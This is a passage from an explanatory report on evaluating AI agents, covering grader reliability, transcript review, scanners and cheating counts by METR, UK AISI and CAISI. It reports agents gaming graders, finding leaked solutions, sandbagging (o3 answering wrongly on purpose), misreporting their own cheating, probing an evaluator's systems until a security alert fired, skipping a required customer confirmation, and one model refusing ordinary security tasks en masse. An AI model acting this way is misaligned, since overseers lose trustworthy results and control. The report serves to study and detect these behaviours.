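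Reviews for the Remote Labor Index are much quicker, averaging 11.4 minutes. With three evaluators and 240 projects, scoring one agent takes about 137 hours of reviewing. In eleven minutes, an evaluator can easily notice that a video is cut short, but could easily miss an error in an engineering drawing that took days to make. Short reviews were therefore more reliable for the poor work of 2025 than they would be for better work. Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluators to agree less as the deliverables became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. They also rechecked every deliverable the evaluators had marked as a success.

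Reviewers can often tell which work came from an AI, and may judge it more harshly or more leniently as a result. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. The maintainers in METR's study could likewise have guessed from the style of the code whether an AI wrote it. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index are told which work is the AI's, because they use the professional's work as the reference.

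Reviewers who inspect only the finished work also miss how the agent produced it. In its 2025 comparison, METR had to exclude several attempts in which the agent had found the developer's own solution on GitHub.

### Model graders in place of experts

A model grader would remove most of the cost. Patwardhan and colleagues trained one, based on GPT-5, to compare finished work as the experts did. It agreed with an expert 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Random verdicts would agree 56% of the time, so the grader's margin over chance was 10 points, about a third smaller than the experts' 15.

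The grader also agreed less with the experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which fits the known tendency of graders to score work by related models higher. Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. The grader was therefore least dependable for comparing the best models. It also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, because it had no internet access, could run only Python and had trouble with sound. OpenAI still recommends comparison by experts.

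The problem persists with stronger models, which preferred their own output to better work by people in Hong's November 2026 tests. Model graders can still save experts' time by rejecting files that won't open or reports with missing sections, but these results give little support for letting them decide whether a model has matched a professional.

### Tasks with no checkable answer

In its evaluations of late 2026, METR separates tasks with checkable answers from tasks that are hard to score. On the checkable tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now succeed half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, a length that has been doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

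The hard-to-score tasks require more judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff assessed the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but a count of zero useful designs cannot show how fast they are improving.

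Training may be one reason for the difference. Developers can automatically reward a model for code that passes tests or for a correct answer in mathematics, but they have no such signal for a good choice of research question. METR suggested in 2025 that models might therefore do better on tasks that are easy to score, in which case benchmarks would overstate their abilities. A model grader could in principle supply the missing signal if its judgement were good enough. Another METR task tested this kind of judgement by having models score philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that the models did worse than people.

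## Review of agent transcripts by people and by models, 2025 to 2026

An expert who judges a finished report and a program that checks a database both see the result of an agent's work, but not how the agent produced it. Attempts with the same score can have very different histories:

| What happened | Automatic score | What the transcript shows |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's refund tool did not work, so the agent could not pay the $40 | fail | an error message after each try |
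| The model declined to handle payments | fail | the refusal |
| In a security task, the agent found the flag in a published solution | pass | the page it opened |
| The agent cancelled order 118 without the confirmation that the shop's rules require | pass | no question to the customer before the cancellation |

The two failures say little about whether the model could do the task, and the two passes give it credit it did not earn.

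Failures with the same score can also differ in how much harm they do. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, compare two coding agents that both score 0, one because of a small syntax error and the other because it deleted a whole branch of a project. If the transcript includes the model's reasoning, it may also show that a wrong answer was deliberate. The paper cites a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should get physics questions wrong because doing too well would bring a penalty.

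Kirgis and colleagues also used transcripts to re-examine τ-bench's airline tasks. They found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had made leading agents' pass^5, the chance of succeeding on all five attempts, nearly 50% too low.

### Reading transcripts by hand

AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from October 2025, describes an early review of 6,390 transcripts. Nine models had each attempted each of 71 security tasks ten times. The researchers read a sample of failed attempts at ten of the tasks, looking for signs of bugs and other problems, then wrote programs to count the signs they had noticed.

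The worst problem was repeated refusals by one model, which AISI calls B4. About 30% of its transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of its messages in those transcripts were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually entered the refusal into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The scorer had recorded all these attempts as ordinary failures.

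Dividing B4's pass rate by 0.7, the share of attempts in which it engaged with the task, would correct for refusals only if they were spread evenly over the tasks. On seven of ten unsolved tasks that AISI examined more closely, B4 ran almost no commands, so its transcripts don't show whether it could have solved them.

Nobody can read thousands of transcripts, so reviewers have to choose. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, a joint guide by UK AISI, METR and other evaluators, suggest looking at attempts such as these:

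- passes that took suspiciously few steps, which may indicate a shortcut
- failures on easy tasks by a model that solved harder ones
- tasks on which repeated attempts got different scores
- attempts that ran into tool errors or stopped at a limit on tokens or messages
- scores just above or below the pass mark

Selecting transcripts this way is good for finding problems, but estimating how common they are requires a random sample. Reviewers can read some transcripts in full and, for others, read only the beginning and end or about five turns on either side of an interesting event.

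Reviewers should note each pattern and where it occurred. AISI regretted not having a stricter procedure for this, and recommends recording whether each feature is present or absent in every transcript read, and how often it occurs there. If reviewers don't record absences, a list of striking examples can make a rare fault look common.

How a score is corrected depends on the fault. If the scorer rejected correct work, the evaluator can change the verdict, as happened with CORE-Bench's overly strict numerical matching. If a tool was broken, it makes more sense to repair it and rerun the attempt, or to leave the attempt out. Rule-breaking is harder to deal with. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, suggests finding and discarding the affected attempts when violations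 are rare. When they are common, it suggests using a model grader to check every attempt and mark those with violations as failures.

An agent's score depends on how the evaluator treats rule violations. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 attempts but breaks the rules in 10 of those 60. Its score is 60% if the evaluator ignores the violations, 50% if the evaluator counts those 10 attempts as failures, and 56% (50 out of 90) if the evaluator discards them. Evaluators should therefore choose a treatment before they see which models it favours.

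### Why evaluators turned to scanners

Reading transcripts by hand is slow and often misses rare behaviour. If 0.3% of transcripts contain cheating, someone who reads 50 chosen at random has a 14% chance of seeing a case (1 − 0.997⁵⁰). Evaluators therefore began to use *scanners*, which search every transcript for a pattern. Simple scanners look for particular words or error codes. Others use a language model to read and label each transcript, much as a model grader judges an answer.

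Two tools made transcripts easier to review. The research organisation Transluce released Docent in March 2025. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* explains that a single transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and that Docent searches transcripts for faulty tasks, scaffold problems and unexpected behaviour. UK AISI and Meridian Labs built the open-source tool Inspect Scout. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, the tool reads logs from Inspect, Claude Code and several other programs, and can compare a scanner's labels with human ones.

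### The seven-step method

Dubois and colleagues illustrate their method by building a scanner for refusals:

1. Decide what the analysis is for. They had run agents on security tasks, including Cybench's, and wanted to know whether anything had made the results invalid.
2. Put the transcripts in a database. They removed incomplete runs, which left 1,247 transcripts from four models.
3. Read some of them. Scores were unexpectedly low, and the transcripts showed agents calling steps too dangerous or giving up halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few cases but missed refusals in other words.
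4. Replace the general question with one about something observable. Here, the question became whether refusals explained the failures. The signs to look for were open refusals and agents that drifted off to do something else.
5. Build the scanner. They had a language model read each whole transcript, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later.
6. Validate the scanner by comparing its labels with human ones.
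7. Use the results, for example to rerun the attempts with refusals or to compare models.

The scanner chose among four labels. *No refusal* meant that the agent honestly tried the task, and *partial refusal* meant that it objected but still made real progress. *Indirect refusal* meant that it avoided the task without openly refusing, and *critical refusal* meant that it kept refusing and never tried.

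In early trials, the scanner sometimes continued the agent's task instead of labelling the transcript, so the prompt had to state the scanner's job clearly. Scanners also sometimes report things that are not in the transcript. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise having scanners cite the relevant passages, which also lets a person check a label quickly. Evaluators need to validate a scanner again whenever they change its underlying model.

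On 400 transcripts with human labels, the scanner had an F1 of 0.998 for detecting refusals. F1 combines the share of refusals it caught with the share of its flags that were right. It chose the correct label out of the four 99.0% of the time.

That is close to perfect, but refusals are relatively easy to recognise, and one researcher supplied the labels. After seeing the results, the team widened *indirect refusal* to include agents that abandon a task and claim it is unsolvable. They checked the revised scanner against the same labelled set, which gives weaker evidence than a test on new transcripts. Because some tasks are broken, the wider definition could also label an agent as refusing when it correctly says a task can't be solved.

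### Faults found on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* of October 2025 applied transcript analysis to several benchmarks. Its developers ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 attempts and 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. Their main percentages come from a small share of the transcripts, 1,634 that Docent labelled from AssistantBench (web research), SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench.

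In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent had run into at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. On AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, the agent violated an explicit instruction in its final answer in more than 60% of failures. In eight cases on AssistantBench, the agent found the benchmark's own answers online.

The 40% figure doesn't show how many failures the obstacles caused, because agents often recover from them. On SciCode and CORE-Bench, almost every run, including the successful ones, contained a failed tool call. Evaluators would have to remove the obstacles and rerun the tasks to find out how many failures they caused. Agents that checked their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark, but the cause is also unclear. Checking may have helped, but an agent that is close to a solution also has more to check.

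The developers read a sample of flagged transcripts to see how often Docent's flags were right. This check does not measure how many cases Docent missed, so the true rates may be higher.

The evidence on faulty set-ups is firmer, because anyone can confirm them by reading the prompt. AssistantBench required agents to return an empty answer if they could not find the information, but the scaffold required an answer with a failure marker. Some agents put an explanation in the answer field, which the scorer marked wrong. A scaffold from τ-bench's official code included real test tasks as examples in its prompt. The developers discovered this only after paying for the runs, and excluded all of that scaffold's results.

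Transcripts also showed serious mistakes that can't be seen from a score of 0, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card. By October 2026 the collection had grown to 29,923 attempts by 54 models, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), so the 2025 percentages cover only the older attempts.

### CAISI's count of successful cheating

In late 2025, CAISI searched its past evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defines cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the task should measure and how it works, so that the result isn't a valid measurement. The paper distinguishes *solution contamination*, where the model gets information that gives away the solution, from *grader gaming*, where it satisfies the scorer without doing the task as intended.

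| Benchmark | Type of cheating | Share of all logs with a pass due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | grader gaming | 4.8% |

These figures are lower bounds and count only cheating that worked. They are percentages of all attempts, including failed ones. If agents passed 20% of the CVE-Bench attempts, for example, cheating in 4.8% of all logs would account for 24% of the passes. CAISI does not give the pass rate alongside these figures, so the actual share of passes that came from cheating could be higher or lower.

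CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a scanner that uses three models. Each model receives a transcript, a list of known kinds of cheating with examples, the original score and the intended solution. Each then rates its confidence that cheating occurred on a scale from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted cases where the average was at least 5.

Giving the scanner the intended solution made it much more reliable. Security tasks hide their flags in many different places, so without the intended solution the models labeled legitimate solutions as shortcuts.

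Vague rules also caused false alarms. CAISI's original instructions for CVE-Bench forbade agents to look up any further information about a vulnerability, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download and study the program's source code. Rewriting rules like this one reduced false alarms and made the test fairer, since an agent that obeyed the old rule would have had less information than one that ignored it.

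CAISI learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI allowed it. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify whether to allow access, so scores that looked comparable were produced under different conditions.

### How accurate scanners are

In July 2026, Mohl and colleagues reported a much harder test than recognising refusals. Their scanners looked for four kinds of flaw in benchmarks:

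- *ground truth access*: the agent can get information that gives away the answer
- *tool failure*: broken software or missing resources make the agent fail
- *answer format ambiguity*: the task leaves out a requirement that the scorer enforces
- *guessing vulnerability*: the agent can pass by guessing

People graded transcripts from 0 (no evidence of a flaw) to 3 (a clear flaw that affects whether attempts pass), and a grade of 2 or more counted as a flaw. The researchers developed the scanners on one set of transcripts, then tested them against 742 human grades of transcripts from another set. Because flaws are rare, they included many transcripts that the scanners had flagged, then reweighted the results to represent the full set.

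| Flaw | Scanner model | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth access | GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Ground truth access | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Tool failure | GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Tool failure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| Answer format ambiguity | GPT-5.4 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| Answer format ambiguity | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.37 |
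| Guessing vulnerability | GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Guessing vulnerability | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.54 |

GPT-5.4 found most tool failures and correctly cleared 89% of the transcripts without one, but its F1 for tool failures is only 0.27 because they were rare. The published figures imply that they affected about 3% of transcripts, or 30 in every 1,000. GPT-5.4 would flag 22 of those 30, but also 107 of the other 970, so only about one flag in six would be right. The flags are still useful if a person checks them, since reading 129 transcripts is much less work than reading 1,000, but they would be a bad basis for changing scores automatically.

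Many mistakes came from missing context. CORE-Bench deliberately leaves software for the agent to install, and GPT-5.4 often reported this as a tool failure. In τ²-bench, a simulated customer gives the agent information, and GPT-5.4 mistook this for the benchmark leaking its answers. The two models often disagreed, so counting a flag from either one raised the sensitivity for format ambiguity to 0.61, but also produced more false alarms.

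The human grades are also imperfect. Reviewers could see the scanners' output while grading the test set, which may have pulled their grades towards it, and they sometimes reasonably disagreed. In one security task, the model apparently reproduced a secret key from its training data. The human grader was unsure whether this was a flaw in the benchmark or fair use of public knowledge, and the scanners' output was also inconclusive.

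Some flaws do not show up in the transcript. When the researchers planted correct solutions in tasks, models often ignored them and worked out their own answers, some of them wrong. A leak can therefore exist in a benchmark for a long time before any agent uses it.

### How many transcripts are enough

Suppose a reviewer finds no flaws in a random sample of transcripts. How large must the sample be to rule out that flaws are common? Let *p* be the share of transcripts with a flaw and *s* the reviewer's sensitivity. The chance that one transcript has a flaw and the reviewer finds it is *ps*, so the chance of finding nothing in *n* transcripts is (1 − *ps*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident, this has to be at most 0.05:

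(1 − *ps*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *ps*)

With a flaw rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 80%, *ps* is 0.04 and *n* is at least 73.4, which means 74 transcripts.

| Sensitivity | Transcripts needed to rule out a 5% flaw rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 59 |
| 80% | 74 |
| 50% | 119 |
| 17% | 351 |

Mohl and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing about 75 transcripts with human reviewers, who they assume find 80% of flaws, and about 120 with scanners that find half. The last row is for a scanner that performs as poorly as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did on tool failures. The formula assumes that someone checks every flag, so false alarms do not count as findings.

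It also assumes that the transcripts are independent. Seventy-five attempts at the same five tasks would provide very little evidence about a benchmark's other tasks. Finding no flaws in a sample of this size rules out only common ones. A reviewer with 80% sensitivity would need about 3,700 transcripts to rule out a flaw as rare as the 0.1% that CAISI found on SWE-bench Verified.

Measuring sensitivity takes even more work, because only transcripts with real flaws count. Mohl and colleagues estimate that a usable figure requires about 100 of them. If 10% of transcripts are flawed, finding 100 means screening about 1,000. They had only ten confirmed tool failures, so the 95% interval for GPT-5.4's sensitivity of 0.74 runs from 0.42 to 1.00.

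### Attempts to cheat, and what models say about them

In July 2026, UK AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of attempted cheating in its own security evaluations. It reports that every model tested attempted a prohibited or out-of-scope shortcut in some runs, without being prompted to. More capable models did not consistently do this more or less often. AISI says this suggests that the details of a model's training matter as well as its ability.

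These figures are not comparable with CAISI's because they include attempts to cheat that may have failed. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that, to its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated them. Attempts still matter for safety. In one evaluation, where a configuration error had made the task impossible, the model tried so persistently to get into AISI's evaluation systems that it set off a security alert. The model did no damage, and AISI has since strengthened its security.

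AISI used a language model to find the attempts in the agents' reasoning and actions. It refined the model to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases that people had identified. The model may still miss some attempts, so the rates are lower bounds.

Asking the agents would have been easier, but the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some of these answers may reflect an honest misunderstanding of the rules, but an evaluator who relied on them would still miss many cases.

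Reviewers also could not rely on a model's visible reasoning to reveal violations. Models often took a prohibited step without mentioning it, and Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to reason before each action, rarely wrote any reasoning for the step in question. In other cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. Reasoning that discusses a violation is therefore useful evidence, but its absence does little to show that no violation occurred, so reviewers have to look at the actions themselves.

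### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can make a result almost impossible to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The result depended on how it treated those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
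|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for measuring what the model did within the rules, but 11.3 hours may understate its ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids assuming that the model would otherwise have failed, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Counting the attempts as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do, and the resulting 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

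METR instead relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had to approve the text before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR also says the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI and METR to notice. It warned that a later model might have learned to avoid detection, so a model whose transcripts show less misbehavior would not necessarily be more trustworthy.

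### Runs too long to read

All these methods depend on a person being able to check at least the passages that a scanner flags. That becomes difficult when one attempt lasts for days and involves dozens of agents. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for such runs, built on Inspect Scout. Transect places everything on one timeline, with a position for each output of the main agent. Some of its scanners extract recorded facts, such as token use or messages from people, while others use a language model to label what the agent was doing. Reviewers can click on any label or event to see its source in the transcript.

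In their example, Claude Opus 4.7 had to do machine-learning research and write a paper about it. It generated about 13 million tokens and started 79 sub-agents, which produced 89% of the text. The timeline shows a long opening phase spent mostly on permissions and other practical problems, with frequent help from a human operator. Later, writing and reviewing the paper took about three quarters of the tokens. The scanner labelled only two of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming hypotheses.

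The agent may have produced few ideas, or the scanner may have missed ideas that came up during other work, because it gave each output only one main label. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat the result as a reason to look at the transcript, not as a finding about the model's ability.

Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each output five times, and all five labels agreed for 82% of the outputs. Consistent labels can still be wrong, and the agent was also Claude Opus 4.7, so the labelling model may miss the same errors the agent does.

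Checks against outside records give firmer evidence. Pilditch and colleagues searched three public databases for the references in the agent's paper and could not confirm 18 of 46, compared with 4 of 69 for the human-written paper on the same question. A missing entry does not prove that the agent invented a reference, but reviewers then know which references to check.

It was harder to establish how the agents had worked together. Transect found 922 cases in which one agent opened a file that another had written, but the purpose was unclear in 558 of them. Even where the purpose was clear, opening a file did not prove that the agent had used its contents.
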